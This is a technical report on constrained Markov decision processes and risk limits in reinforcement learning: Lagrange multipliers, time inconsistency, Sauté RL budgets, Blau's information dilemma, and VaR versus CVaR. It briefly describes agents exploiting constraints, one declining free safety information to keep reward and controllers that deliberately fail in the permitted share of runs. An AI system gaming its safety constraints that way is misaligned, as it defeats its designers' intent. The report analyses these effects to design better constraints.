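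A stationary policy may still have to randomise every time it returns to that state. Feinberg and Shwartz also proved that there is an optimal policy that stops randomising after a finite number of steps, though its choices before then depend on the time as well as the state. Denardo and colleagues show that the agent can instead randomise once, before the run begins, by drawing one policy from a list of at most K + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in a single state. This gives the same expected reward and costs as the stationary policy.

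Randomising also removes the gap in Geibel and Wysotzki's method. In the earlier example with a cap of 0.15, the algorithm returned a policy with value 0 and missed one with value 4. If the agent instead picks the riskiest policy (risk 0.2, value 10) with probability 0.75 and the safest (risk 0, value 0) with probability 0.25, its risk is exactly 0.15 and its value is 7.5. No weight selects the policy with value 4 because this kind of mixture beats it.

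### The best policy without randomness

Randomness is unwelcome in many applications. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is easier to predict and implement, and agents can coordinate more easily when each knows what the others will do.

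Such policies are much harder to optimise. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, showed that finding the best one under constraints is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also yield fast algorithms for a large class of problems for which none is known. The proof shows that a special case is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return to the start.

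To see the connection, let the states be N towns and the actions the roads out of each town. The agent earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is in the starting town. A stationary policy without randomness always takes the same road out of a given town, so it either returns to the start every L steps, for some L no greater than N, or never returns. Its discounted number of visits to the start is 1/(1 − γᴸ) if it returns and 1 if it doesn't. If the cap on discounted cost is 1/(1 − γᴺ), any loop shorter than N towns returns too often and breaks the cap, so the agent can earn a reward equal to the cap only by visiting every town once before returning.

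With ten towns and γ = 0.9, the cap is about 1.54. A five-town loop scores about 2.44, so it is not allowed. But an agent that may randomise can follow that loop with probability 0.37 and otherwise take a road that never returns, if there is one. This also scores 1.54 whether or not a full tour exists, so the agent no longer has to solve the hard problem of whether there is a full tour.

McMahan's algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy when the horizon is finite and there is one cap on expected cost. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the inverse of the permitted error. The algorithm swaps the objective and the constraint, looking for the policy with the lowest expected cost that achieves at least a given value. It adds the value still to be achieved to each state's description, and rounds these values to limit how many there are. Because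 it rounds values rather than costs, the policy still respects the cap. The resulting policies can depend on the past through the value still to be achieved. With two caps, even finding one deterministic policy that meets both can be NP-hard.

None of this closes the gap in the two-route problem, where the best policy without randomness is easy to find but has a value of only 1, compared with 2.8 for the best policy with randomness.

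### The multiplier as a price

Another way to solve a CMDP is to replace the cap with a price λ for each unit of cost. For a single cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(D(π) − q).

L subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of cost above the cap and adds λ for each unit below it. For a fixed λ, the term λq is the same for every policy, so maximising L means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r(s, a) − λd(s, a). This MDP has an optimal deterministic policy.

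Call this maximum g(λ). It is never less than the best value achievable under the cap, because any policy that respects the cap has L(π, λ) ≥ R(π). Each price therefore gives an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the price with the lowest one. In the two-route problem,

g(λ) = max(1, 10 − 0.05λ) + 0.01λ.

The maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is 10 when the Lagrange multiplier is 0, 6 when it is 100 and 4 when it is 300. Its minimum over all multipliers is 2.8, at a multiplier of 180, which equals the value of the best policy that satisfies the cap. Altman proved that these two values are always equal in a finite CMDP with discounted costs. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) extends this result to countably many states and undiscounted total costs, under conditions that limit how long runs last or how fast costs can grow.

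The minimising multiplier measures how much reward the agent would gain, per unit of risk, from a slightly looser cap. Raising the cap from 0.01 to 0.011 lets the rover take the fast route 22% of the time instead of 20%. This adds 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 to its value, or 180 per unit of risk. The multiplier stays at 180 until the cap reaches 0.05. Above that, the rover can always take the fast route, so loosening the cap gains nothing and the multiplier is 0. In general, either the multiplier is 0 or the optimal policy uses the whole allowance. This condition is called complementary slackness.

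The dual can also be written as a linear program. Its variables are the price λ and a value φ(s) for each state:

minimise Σₛ μ(s)φ(s) + λq

subject to φ(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λd(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a)φ(s′) for every s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

The constraints of the dual linear program are those of an ordinary MDP in which the agent's reward is reduced by a weighted penalty for its costs. The state values and the penalty weight are both variables of the program, so solving it finds them together.

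Chen and colleagues also require the Slater condition, which says that some policy meets every cap strictly. This keeps the multiplier within a known range. If a policy π̃ has a cost below the cap, and no policy that meets the cap is worth more than V, the multiplier is at most

(V − R(π̃)) / (q − D(π̃)).

The safe route is such a policy, with a value of 1 and a cost of 0. If the designer knows only that no policy is worth more than 10, the multiplier is at most (10 − 1)/0.01 = 900. Using the true optimum of 2.8 instead gives a bound of (2.8 − 1)/0.01 = 180, which is the multiplier's exact value.

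Suppose the cap on risk is 0. The safe route meets it, but no policy has a risk below 0, so the Slater condition fails. Always taking the safe route still solves the capped problem. But every Lagrange multiplier of 180 or more is now optimal in the dual, and the formula for the multiplier's upper limit divides by zero. An algorithm that searches for the multiplier could let it grow without bound. A designer who wants zero risk would do better to remove the dangerous actions from the model.

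### A penalty compared with a cap

The multiplier lets us compare a cap with the simpler method of subtracting a fixed penalty for each catastrophe and solving an ordinary MDP. With a penalty of λ, the safe route still scores 1, and the fast route scores 10 − 0.05λ.

| Penalty for a catastrophe | Score of safe route | Score of fast route | Choice | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Fast | 0.05 |
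| 100 | 1 | 5 | Fast | 0.05 |
| 179 | 1 | 1.05 | Fast | 0.05 |
| 180 | 1 | 1 | Tie | Anything from 0 to 0.05 |
| 181 | 1 | 0.95 | Safe | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −40 | Safe | 0 |

If the penalty is below 180, the rover always takes the fast route, with five times the permitted risk. If it is above 180, the rover always takes the safe route and forgoes nearly two thirds of the achievable value. At exactly 180, the two routes and every mixture of them tie. The optimal policy is among these mixtures, but so are policies that break the cap. As Chen and colleagues stress, a policy that is optimal at the right penalty does not necessarily solve the CMDP. The designer also has to choose the mixture that meets the cap.

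The same tie affects algorithms that adjust the Lagrange multiplier on risk step by step, as many deep reinforcement learning methods do. Suppose the rover takes whichever route scores higher, and the multiplier then changes in proportion to the risk minus the cap. After a fast trip the difference is 0.04, so the multiplier rises. After a safe trip it is −0.01, so the multiplier falls by a quarter as much. The rover keeps switching, with about four safe trips for every fast one, and the average of its policies is optimal although no single one is. For this reason, Chen and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it generates.

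A cap also works better than a penalty when the rewards change. If a new instrument makes the fast route worth 20 instead of 10, the threshold penalty rises from 180 to 19/0.05 = 380. A penalty of 200, which used to keep the rover on the safe route, is now too small, and the rover takes the fast route with a risk of 5%. Under the cap, the rover still takes the fast route one time in five, so its risk stays at 1% while its value rises to 4.8. A cap therefore suits a designer who can say what probability of catastrophe is acceptable but not how large the penalty for a catastrophe should be.

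A good argument for a penalty is that it deducts the same amount of reward for every catastrophe, whereas separate caps imply different penalties in different places. Suppose that one rover has the original routes and another has the more valuable fast route, each with a cap of 0.01. Their total reward is 2.8 + 4.8 = 7.6. If the first rover always took the safe route and the second used both allowances, the total would be 1 + 8.6 = 9.6, with the same expected number of catastrophes. Separate caps lose reward whenever their multipliers differ. A single cap on the total would avoid this, but it would let the second rover run a 2% risk, which its operators might not accept.

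A cap also gives the agent no reason to reduce its risk below the limit. If two routes have the same expected reward and risks of 0 and 0.01, both are optimal in a CMDP with a cap of 0.01, while any positive penalty on risk favours the safer one. If every policy exceeds the cap, the CMDP has no solution, but an agent with a penalty still has a best policy.

### How large a problem the program can handle

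Linear programming solves the problem without comparing policies one by one. A map with 100 squares and three actions per square has 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) deterministic policies, but its linear program has only 300 variables.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, contrasts it with earlier polynomial methods, which could need more arithmetic operations when the data had more digits. The practical limit is still the number of states, because the program needs a variable for every action in every state.

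That number grows quickly once the description of a state includes more than a position. Suppose the rover is exploring a map of 100 squares, each at one of five heights. To plan what to observe, it needs a separate state for each possible record of what it has already observed. Each square is either unseen or recorded at one of the five heights, so there are up to 6¹⁰⁰ combinations, or more than 10⁷⁷, before counting the rover's position.

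Lagrange multipliers make a large problem easier to solve when its parts are linked only by a shared cost limit. For example, ten rovers on separate four-square maps have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint states. If the rovers move independently and share only a cap on their total expected cost, each can plan alone once the multiplier is fixed, which leaves only 40 states to consider in total. Chen and colleagues use this property to plan stocks of several products under a shared budget and to assign customers to groups of servers.

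The program also requires explicit transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement by estimating the value and cost of each policy from sampled runs.

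## Whether a cap on risk gives consistent decisions over time

Altman's linear program finds the best policy from a given starting point. In an ordinary MDP, an agent that later solved the problem again from its current state could not improve on its original plan. With a cap on risk, the agent may then prefer a different policy, because the same cap applied from a later state permits different policies.

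### Haviv's example

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, gave a small example of this, which Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through in detail. The agent starts in state x, where it has no choice to make. Half of all runs go from there to chain 1, a group of states that the agent never leaves. It earns nothing there and spends 20% of its time in bad states. The other half go to state y, where the agent chooses between two actions:

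- Action a leads to chain 2, with a reward of 10 per step and 5% of the time in bad states.
- Action b leads to chain 3, with a reward of 20 per step and 10% of the time in bad states.

The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 0.125. For an agent that starts at x, this share is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 under action a and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 under action b. The agent must therefore choose a. It can't randomise between the two, because a already reaches the limit and any chance of choosing b would exceed it. But an agent that started at y would choose b, which doubles the reward and gives a share of only 0.1.

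This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which an optimal policy remains optimal from any state it leads to. Methods such as Q-learning rely on this principle when they compute an action's value from the values of the states that may follow, regardless of how the agent got there. In Haviv's example, a planner working backwards this way would choose b at y, and the resulting plan from x would exceed the cap.

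Haviv's example depends on the MDP being multichain. The agent cannot move between the chains, and how often it visits bad states depends on which chain it enters. In a unichain MDP, a policy that meets a cap on a long-run average from one starting state meets it from every starting state.

Problems with catastrophes usually have this structure too, since a destroyed agent and a safe one cannot reach each other's states. Suppose half of all rovers land on rough ground, where 20% are lost, and the others can take either a slow route with a 5% risk of loss or a fast one with a 10% risk. A 12.5% cap on the risk of the whole mission requires the slow route, even for a rover that knows it has landed well.

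The multiplier, which sets the penalty for visiting bad states, helps to explain the reversal. Switching from a to b at y gains 10 points and adds 0.05 to the frequency of bad states, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 200 points per unit of frequency. The plan from x requires a penalty of at least 200, but the cap does not bind for an agent that starts at y, so its penalty is 0. An agent that kept the same penalty throughout would not change its plan. Caps on CVaR, the average loss over the worst outcomes, can cause similar reversals.

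### Carrying forward what is left of the cap

Chong and colleagues reply that the original policy is still optimal at y, but under a different cap. Chain 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the overall frequency, which leaves 0.025 of the original cap for the half of runs that reach y. The residual cap at y is therefore 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, and only action a meets it.

Their theorem assumes that one constant satisfies a version of Bellman's equation in every chain the agent may enter. Haviv's example violates this assumption, but a simpler argument gives the same result. If another policy at y earned more while staying within 0.05, the planner could have included it in the original plan without exceeding 0.125, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

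The agent can also calculate residual caps as it goes. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) describes a method by Chen and Blankenship in which the agent chooses an action together with a new cap for each possible next state. In Haviv's example, the caps for chain 1 and y must average no more than 0.125. The cap for chain 1 must be at least 0.2, so the cap for y can be at most 0.05. Bellman's principle then holds again if the current cap is part of the state.

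This makes the decisions consistent, but the choice at y still depends on chain 1, which the agent can no longer enter. Chong and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and they give an example, "squander or save", in which a residual cap is far too loose. A person wins a lottery with a small probability ε, and the cap on the expected frequency of being broke is 0.3. Those who don't win can buy a yacht, which gives a frequency of 0.4, or do without, which gives 0.2. If they may not randomise, they have to do without. That leaves an allowance of 0.1 unused in nearly every run, and all of it passes to the winners, whose residual cap is

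0.3 + 0.1 × (1 − ε)/ε.

For ε = 0.01, this is 10.2. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so the cap doesn't limit the winner, and the optimal plan is to squander the money. This happens because winners are too rare to affect the average, not because they can afford more.

Another possible reply is to apply the original cap separately from every state. This would stop the lottery winner from squandering, because the limit at that point would be 0.3. It also makes the agent's decisions consistent, because the same policies are allowed wherever planning begins. But in Haviv's example the cap then applies from x as well as from y, so the agent still has to choose a and Haviv's complaint remains unanswered. If the planner settles the choice at y using only the cap at y, the agent chooses b and the frequency from x rises to 0.15, which breaks the original cap.

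### Limiting every run

Haviv's solution was a sample-path constraint, which limits how often bad states occur in each run rather than on average across runs. A policy then meets the limit from the start only if it also does so from every state the agent may reach. The lottery winner can no longer squander the money, but may still buy a yacht if the winner is then broke no more often than the limit allows.

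But Haviv's example then has no solution, because half of all runs enter chain 1, where the frequency is 0.2 whatever the agent does, which is above the limit of 0.125. Haviv acknowledged this problem, and Chong and colleagues propose solving it by constraining only what a decision can affect. The choice at y affects whether the agent enters chain 2 or chain 3, so the limit should apply only to those chains. The agent can then choose b.

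This rule is sensible for judging the choice at y, but it no longer meets the original limit, because the average frequency is now 0.15. An owner who can accept losing only one rover in eight still has to count those lost on rough ground. If an earlier decision affected the chance of entering chain 1, that decision would need its own constraint.

A sample-path constraint, which limits the total harm in every run, can allow some harm only if the harm accumulates gradually, as wear and energy use do. When the unwanted event is a single catastrophe, a run's total is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so any limit below 1 requires a risk of zero.

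### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Piunovskiy studies constraints of this kind, where the total cost must stay within a budget d with probability 1. The method adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and makes the loss infinite once that cost exceeds d. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP, to which Bellman's principle applies.

One of Piunovskiy's examples is a server that handles one customer at a time and turns away anyone who arrives while it is busy. It can work faster at an extra cost of e per step, and the total extra cost may not exceed d. The best policy is to work fast whenever a customer is being served and at least e of the budget remains. The limit is easy to meet because the cost of each step is known in advance. Piunovskiy notes that almost-sure constraints frequently have no feasible policy, but resource budgets like this one often do.

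Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the same construction to reinforcement learning. The agent observes its usual state s and its remaining budget z, which starts at d. After a step with safety cost l(s, a), the budget becomes

z′ = (z − l(s, a)) / γ,

where γ is the discount factor for safety costs. Dividing by γ allows for the fact that later costs count for less. Without discounting, the agent simply subtracts each cost. As long as z is at least 0, the agent incurs the normal cost of the task. Once z is negative, it incurs a large penalty n at every step instead.

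Sootla and colleagues prove that Bellman's equation holds for any finite penalty n, under mild conditions, and that as n grows, the optimal value approaches the optimal value under an infinite penalty. If some policy has a finite expected cost under the infinite penalty, the optimal policy for that penalty also solves the almost-sure problem, because any policy that exceeded the budget with positive probability would have an infinite expected cost.

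The remaining budget is all the agent needs to know about the risks it has already taken. Suppose a rover may spend at most ten minutes per run close to the crater's edge, and a shortcut along the edge takes four. A rover that has used five minutes can take the shortcut, but one that has used seven can't. Unlike Haviv's agent at y, neither rover has to consider what might have happened in other runs.

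In an experiment on balancing a double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the agent. The agent became overcautious, left part of the budget unused and did worse on the task. Because the budget is part of the state, it can also vary between runs. Agents trained with a budget of 60 and then given 40 or 80 did about as well as agents trained for those budgets, although a few runs exceeded the budget.

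The theoretical guarantee applies to the exact solution with an infinite penalty. The experiments used finite penalties, and raising the penalty n to 10,000 or more increased the number of runs that broke the limit, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

A designer who knows the hazards could limit the probability of a catastrophe by giving each run a risk budget and subtracting each move's probability of causing a catastrophe. If these probabilities never add up to more than 0.05 in any run, the overall risk is at most 0.05. This is stricter than capping the average total across runs, because a run with a low total cannot offset one that exceeds 0.05.

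In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) use a gentler penalty for tasks that never end. They also add the accumulated violation to the state, but safe steps can offset earlier violations. The penalty for each further violation grows with the accumulated total, up to a fixed maximum. For an unknown MDP, they prove that both the regret and the total violation over T steps grow roughly in proportion to √T, so the average violation per step tends to zero. Their proof requires a weakly communicating MDP, which excludes Haviv's example and any trap that the agent could have avoided.

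### When free information lowers the expected reward

The agent's knowledge, as well as its state, can change during a run, and this causes a related problem. A chance constraint caps the probability of a specified bad event. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which free information makes a decision-maker with such a constraint worse off, and perfect information makes it worse off than partial information does.

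For example, an agent can either act and gain 10 points or stop and gain nothing. Acting causes a catastrophe in 4% of cases, and the cap on risk is 5%. The agent gains the 10 points even if there is a catastrophe, because only the cap takes catastrophes into account. Without further information, the agent acts.

Suppose that a free test reveals whether this is one of the 4% of cases, and that the cap applies after the test. In those cases, acting has a 100% risk, so the agent must stop. In the other 96%, the risk is zero and the agent acts. Its expected gain is 0.96 × 10 = 9.6, so the test has a value of −0.4, even though it prevents every catastrophe. A partial test that detects half of the dangerous cases and never gives a false alarm has a value of −0.2.

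| Information | Where the cap applies | Expected gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | To the single decision | 10 | 4% |
| Partial test | After each result | 9.8 | 2% |
| Perfect test | After each result | 9.6 | 0 |
| Either test | To the whole plan | 10 | 4% |

Information can also have a positive value under such a cap. If 6% of cases were dangerous, an agent that had no test and couldn't randomise would have to stop and gain nothing. With the perfect test, it could act in the 94% of cases that were safe and expect to gain 9.4.

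The loss cannot occur if the cap applies to the risk of the whole plan, averaged over the possible test results. The agent can always ignore the test and act as it would have without it, with the same gain and the same overall risk. Extra information may therefore raise the best expected gain but can't reduce it.

A drawback of a cap on the whole plan is that the agent must act to gain 10 points even when the test shows that a catastrophe is certain. Such cases make up only 4% of the total, so the plan stays within the 5% cap. The lottery winner squanders the money for the same reason.

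### The dispute that followed

Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in the 1950s, disputed Blau's analysis in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975) and complained that Blau had only sketched the broader philosophical objections. Hogan and colleagues, by contrast, criticized the method in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared it with models that include the cost of corrective action once the outcome is known, and called it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". In *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986), LaValle compared the best achievable results under different assumptions about what the decision-maker learns. A later review credits this analysis with rigorously confirming the problem.

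The other defence was to restate the problem in terms of utility. In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), Jagannathan used a utility function under which information never has negative value. In *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987), LaValle objected that this changed the problem and so did not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan replied in *Response* (1987) with a counterexample to part of LaValle's reasoning. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), Nau used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

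LaValle's objection applies to the simple case above. Suppose the agent subtracts 100 points for a catastrophe instead of obeying a cap. Acting without the test is then worth 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 6, and using the test is worth 9.6, so the test gains 3.6 points. But the gain comes from the penalty, which is not part of the original problem.

The dispute later resurfaced in climate economics. A chapter of *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis* (Lorenz, 2011), written with Matthias Schmidt and others, discusses targets such as keeping the probability of exceeding 2°C of warming below a fixed level. In its example, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and the probability of exceeding the threshold may be at most 50%. If nobody will learn which case is true, a policy strict enough for the low and medium cases suffices, with a risk of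 one third. If the true case becomes known before the policy is chosen, and the cap applies after that, the policy must be strict enough for whichever case is true. If the policies for the three cases cost 1, 2 and 6, for instance, learning raises the expected cost from 2 to 3.

Learning can also make the target impossible to meet. If no policy can prevent warming above 2°C in the high-sensitivity case, the 50% target can be met only until that case turns out to be true. Haviv's sample-path constraint fails in the same way when a run enters chain 1.

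### The case against caps and the case for them

Critics of caps argue from expected utility. Someone who maximises expected utility never loses by receiving free information, because they can always ignore it. Under a cap that applies after the test, the calculation includes the 0.4 points of lost gain but not the benefit of the catastrophes avoided. Lorenz and coauthors therefore propose minimising a weighted sum of costs and risk instead.

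Critics also ask why a particular percentage should matter so much. Schreyer and Held (2020), in *How to formulate climate targets under uncertainty and anticipated future learning*, are sympathetic to climate targets but find no reason why a small increase in risk should be much worse at one nonzero level than at another. They think a limit of zero is easier to justify, because being certain to avoid an intolerable outcome differs in kind from being very likely to avoid it. But such a limit is often impossible to meet.

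Schreyer and Held give the best reply on the value of information. The person who learns gives up more but also faces less risk, so comparing only the losses doesn't show that this person is worse off. In the simple case, the person who takes the test gives up 0.4 points and reduces the risk from 4% to zero. Someone who sets a cap because catastrophe matters may well consider this a good exchange.

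The consistency that expected utility requires can be separated into three principles. Under consequentialism, a decision should not depend on events that could have happened but didn't. Under time consistency, people should carry out the choices they correctly expected to make. Under context-independence, it should make no difference whether someone commits to a choice before receiving information or makes it afterwards.

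The residual cap in Haviv's example violates consequentialism, because the choice at y depends on chain 1. Schreyer and Held consider this dangerous in climate policy, since future governments could excuse their decisions by pointing to what they would have done in other circumstances. A cap that applies after learning violates context-independence instead, since before the test the agent could commit to acting, but after a bad result it is not allowed to act. Schreyer and Held consider this violation more acceptable, because a supporter of the target may want the probability to stay within the limit whatever the evidence is.

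Caps also have a practical advantage, since people may agree on an acceptable risk without agreeing on how heavily to penalize a catastrophe. Schreyer and Held point out that this advantage weakens once learning is possible, because the target may be impossible to meet after bad news, and a plan needs a rule for those cases. One rule they discuss is to keep the risk as low as possible.

Their defence of caps works for a person who values the lower risk, but a reinforcement-learning agent usually maximises only its reward within the cap. If the cap applies after every observation and the agent can choose whether to take the test, it will decline, because declining gives 10 points and taking the test gives 9.6. A designer could prevent this by making the test compulsory, or by keeping a cap on the whole plan and adding a penalty of more than 10 points for a catastrophe. With the penalty, the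 agent would take the test and stop if the result was bad, but the whole-plan cap would still make the choice at y depend on chain 1.

Economists are also trying to combine the two approaches. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (July 2026) describes a framework by Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz that treats measurable climate damage separately from the risks that motivate a precautionary target, instead of reducing both to a single damage estimate or limit.

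## Chance constraints and CVaR as limits on bad outcomes

The chance constraints in the dispute over Blau's example concern a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. Damage, wear and delay build up over a run instead, so a designer who wants to cap them also has to say how much is too much. A chance constraint on accumulated cost does this with two numbers, a limit ℓ and a permitted probability α. If C is the total cost of a run, the constraint is

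P(C > ℓ) ≤ α.

The best action can depend on how much cost the run has already accumulated, as with Sootla and colleagues' safety budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore allows policies that depend on the run's history as well as its current state.

The corresponding quantity in finance is value at risk (VaR), the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with probability at most α. The chance constraint holds exactly when the VaR is no more than ℓ (Tangri and Calliess, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2026).

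### What a chance constraint leaves out

Suppose a policy's total cost is 0 with probability 0.95, 40 with probability 0.04 and 1,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected cost is 11.6, and its probability of exceeding 25 is 0.05, so it meets a chance constraint with a limit of 25 and α = 0.05. It would still meet the constraint if the worst cost were a million, because the constraint restricts only the probability of exceeding the limit, not the size of the excess.

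Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.05, these are the runs that cost 40 or 1,000, so

CVaR = (0.04 × 40 + 0.01 × 1,000) / 0.05 = 232.

| Measure | Worst cost 1,000 | Worst cost 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 11.6 | 10,001.6 |
| Probability of exceeding 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 232 | 200,032 |

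At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost. As α shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst possible cost.

A chance constraint also gives an agent no reason to limit the damage once a run has exceeded the limit. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes a worse effect, in which a controller actively causes violations in the permitted share of runs because failing has a lower operating cost than staying safe. In one simulated environment, the standard controller's operating cost averaged 16.38 in safe runs and only 0.96 in unsafe ones. The paper proposes optimising only the cost of the safe runs. With dynamic programming, this raised the average cost to 6.85 in unsafe runs and lowered it to 16.23 in safe ones. The cost of safe runs also fell in the three other environments. With reinforcement learning instead, safe runs had a higher cost than the standard controller's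 in three of the four environments.

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) describes another fault of VaR, which is that the VaR of a combination can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose each of two robots independently has a 4% chance of causing a cost of 100. At α = 0.05, each has a VaR of 0. Together they have a 7.8% chance of causing some cost, so the pair has a VaR of 100. An owner who checked the robots separately would approve both, even though the pair breaks the constraint. CVaR does not have this fault. It is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

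VaR and CVaR can also rank actions differently. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, compare a certain cost of 0.5 with a gamble that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the gamble has a lower VaR than the certain cost (0 against 0.5) but a higher CVaR (2 against 0.5).

### Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula

The definition of CVaR suggests finding the VaR first, to identify the worst outcomes, and then averaging. Rockafellar and Uryasev replaced these two steps with a single minimisation:

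CVaR_α(C) = min over s of { s + (1/α) E[max(C − s, 0)] }.

Here s is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the cost exceeds it. Raising s by one unit adds 1 to the expression but lowers the last term by P(C > s)/α. Raising s therefore reduces the expression as long as P(C > s) is above α, so the minimum occurs at the VaR. In the example, a threshold of 100 gives 280, while every threshold from 0 to 40 gives the minimum of 232. The lowest of these, 0, is the VaR.

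Rockafellar and Uryasev's proof assumes that the cost has a continuous distribution. Their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), extends the theory to discrete distributions like the one above. The formula is useful because it requires only an average, which a designer can estimate from sampled runs. It also implies that CVaR is never below VaR, so a policy whose CVaR is at most ℓ also meets the chance constraint. The reverse does not hold, since the example policy meets the chance constraint at a limit of 25 but has a CVaR more than nine times that limit.

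Readers have to check which fraction α refers to in each paper. In this report α is always the worst fraction, so a smaller α means more caution. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β = 0.95 for the worst 5% and use α for the threshold. Bäuerle and Ott write τ = 0.95 and call the measure average value at risk. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, write α = 0.95 for the same 5%. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use both conventions within a few paragraphs. The two conventions are easy to confuse. In the example, the average over the worst 95% of outcomes is only 12.2, so a designer who confused them would wrongly approve the policy under a cap of 25.

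### When the only harm is a single catastrophe

Suppose that the only cost is 1 for a catastrophe, which happens with probability p. If p is less than α, the worst fraction α of runs contains all the catastrophes and some harmless runs, and its average cost is p/α. If p is at least α, the worst fraction consists entirely of catastrophes, and its average cost is 1. Therefore

CVaR_α = min(1, p/α).

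At α = 0.05, capping CVaR at 0.2 means capping the probability of catastrophe, p, at 0.01. A CVaR cap of 0.1 at α = 0.1 has the same effect, and so does Geibel and Wysotzki's cap of 0.01 on the expected cost. The CVaR cap here is a rescaled cap on p, and setting the catastrophe's cost to 1,000 instead of 1 changes nothing if the cap also rises a thousandfold. A CVaR cap does more than limit p only when harms differ in size, as when a rover can scratch a wheel, lose an instrument or fall into the crater.

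For a single catastrophe, CVaR can be less informative than the expected cost, because it stays at 1 once the probability of catastrophe, p, exceeds α. An agent that minimises CVaR at α = 0.05 therefore gains nothing by reducing p from 0.5 to 0.1, although this prevents four catastrophes in five.

### Adding accumulated cost to the state

An example from Bäuerle and Ott shows that Bellman's principle fails for CVaR. The problem has two steps, a discount factor of 0.4 and α = 0.5. An agent can move to a harmless state at a cost of 0.5. If it waits, it incurs no immediate cost but has an even chance of moving to a bad state, which has a cost of 1 at the next step.

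Paying at once gives a CVaR of 0.5. Waiting gives 0.4, because half of all runs reach the bad state and incur a discounted cost of 0.4. Those runs make up the worst half, so the agent's second choice in the other runs does not affect the CVaR. Even if it paid 0.5 then, which discounting reduces to 0.2, the CVaR would still be 0.4. But paying at that point is pointless, because only one step is left and waiting costs nothing. A plan that minimises CVaR from the start can therefore include a choice that is clearly bad by the time the agent has to make it.

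Bäuerle and Ott's solution starts from the minimisation formula. For a fixed threshold s, the only part that depends on the policy is the expected excess over s, and an ordinary MDP can minimise this if the threshold becomes part of the state:

1. Choose a starting threshold s.
2. After each cost c, replace the threshold by (s − c)/γ, where γ is the discount factor.
3. At the end of the run, charge the agent for the amount, if any, by which the threshold has fallen below 0, discounted back to the start.
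4. Find the policy with the lowest expected charge, divide that charge by α and add s.
5. Repeat for other starting thresholds and keep the best result.

Without discounting, a rover that starts with a threshold of 40 and takes 30 points of damage has 10 left. Another 25 points would exceed that by 15 and add 15 to its penalty. Sootla and colleagues update their safety budget the same way, but their agent incurs a large fixed penalty at every step after the budget runs out, whereas here the penalty grows with the overrun.

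Bäuerle and Ott prove that, under technical conditions, an optimal policy needs no information about the past beyond the current state and the remaining threshold. The method also removes the inconsistency for an agent that keeps its original s and carries the remainder forward. In the two-step example, a starting threshold of 0 achieves the best CVaR, 0.4. With that threshold, the pointless payment would add to the charge, so the agent does not make it.

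The same technique works for other risk measures. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) keeps the remaining target in the state but makes the final cost 1 or 0, so the agent minimises a probability. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks accumulated cost for a broader class of risk measures.

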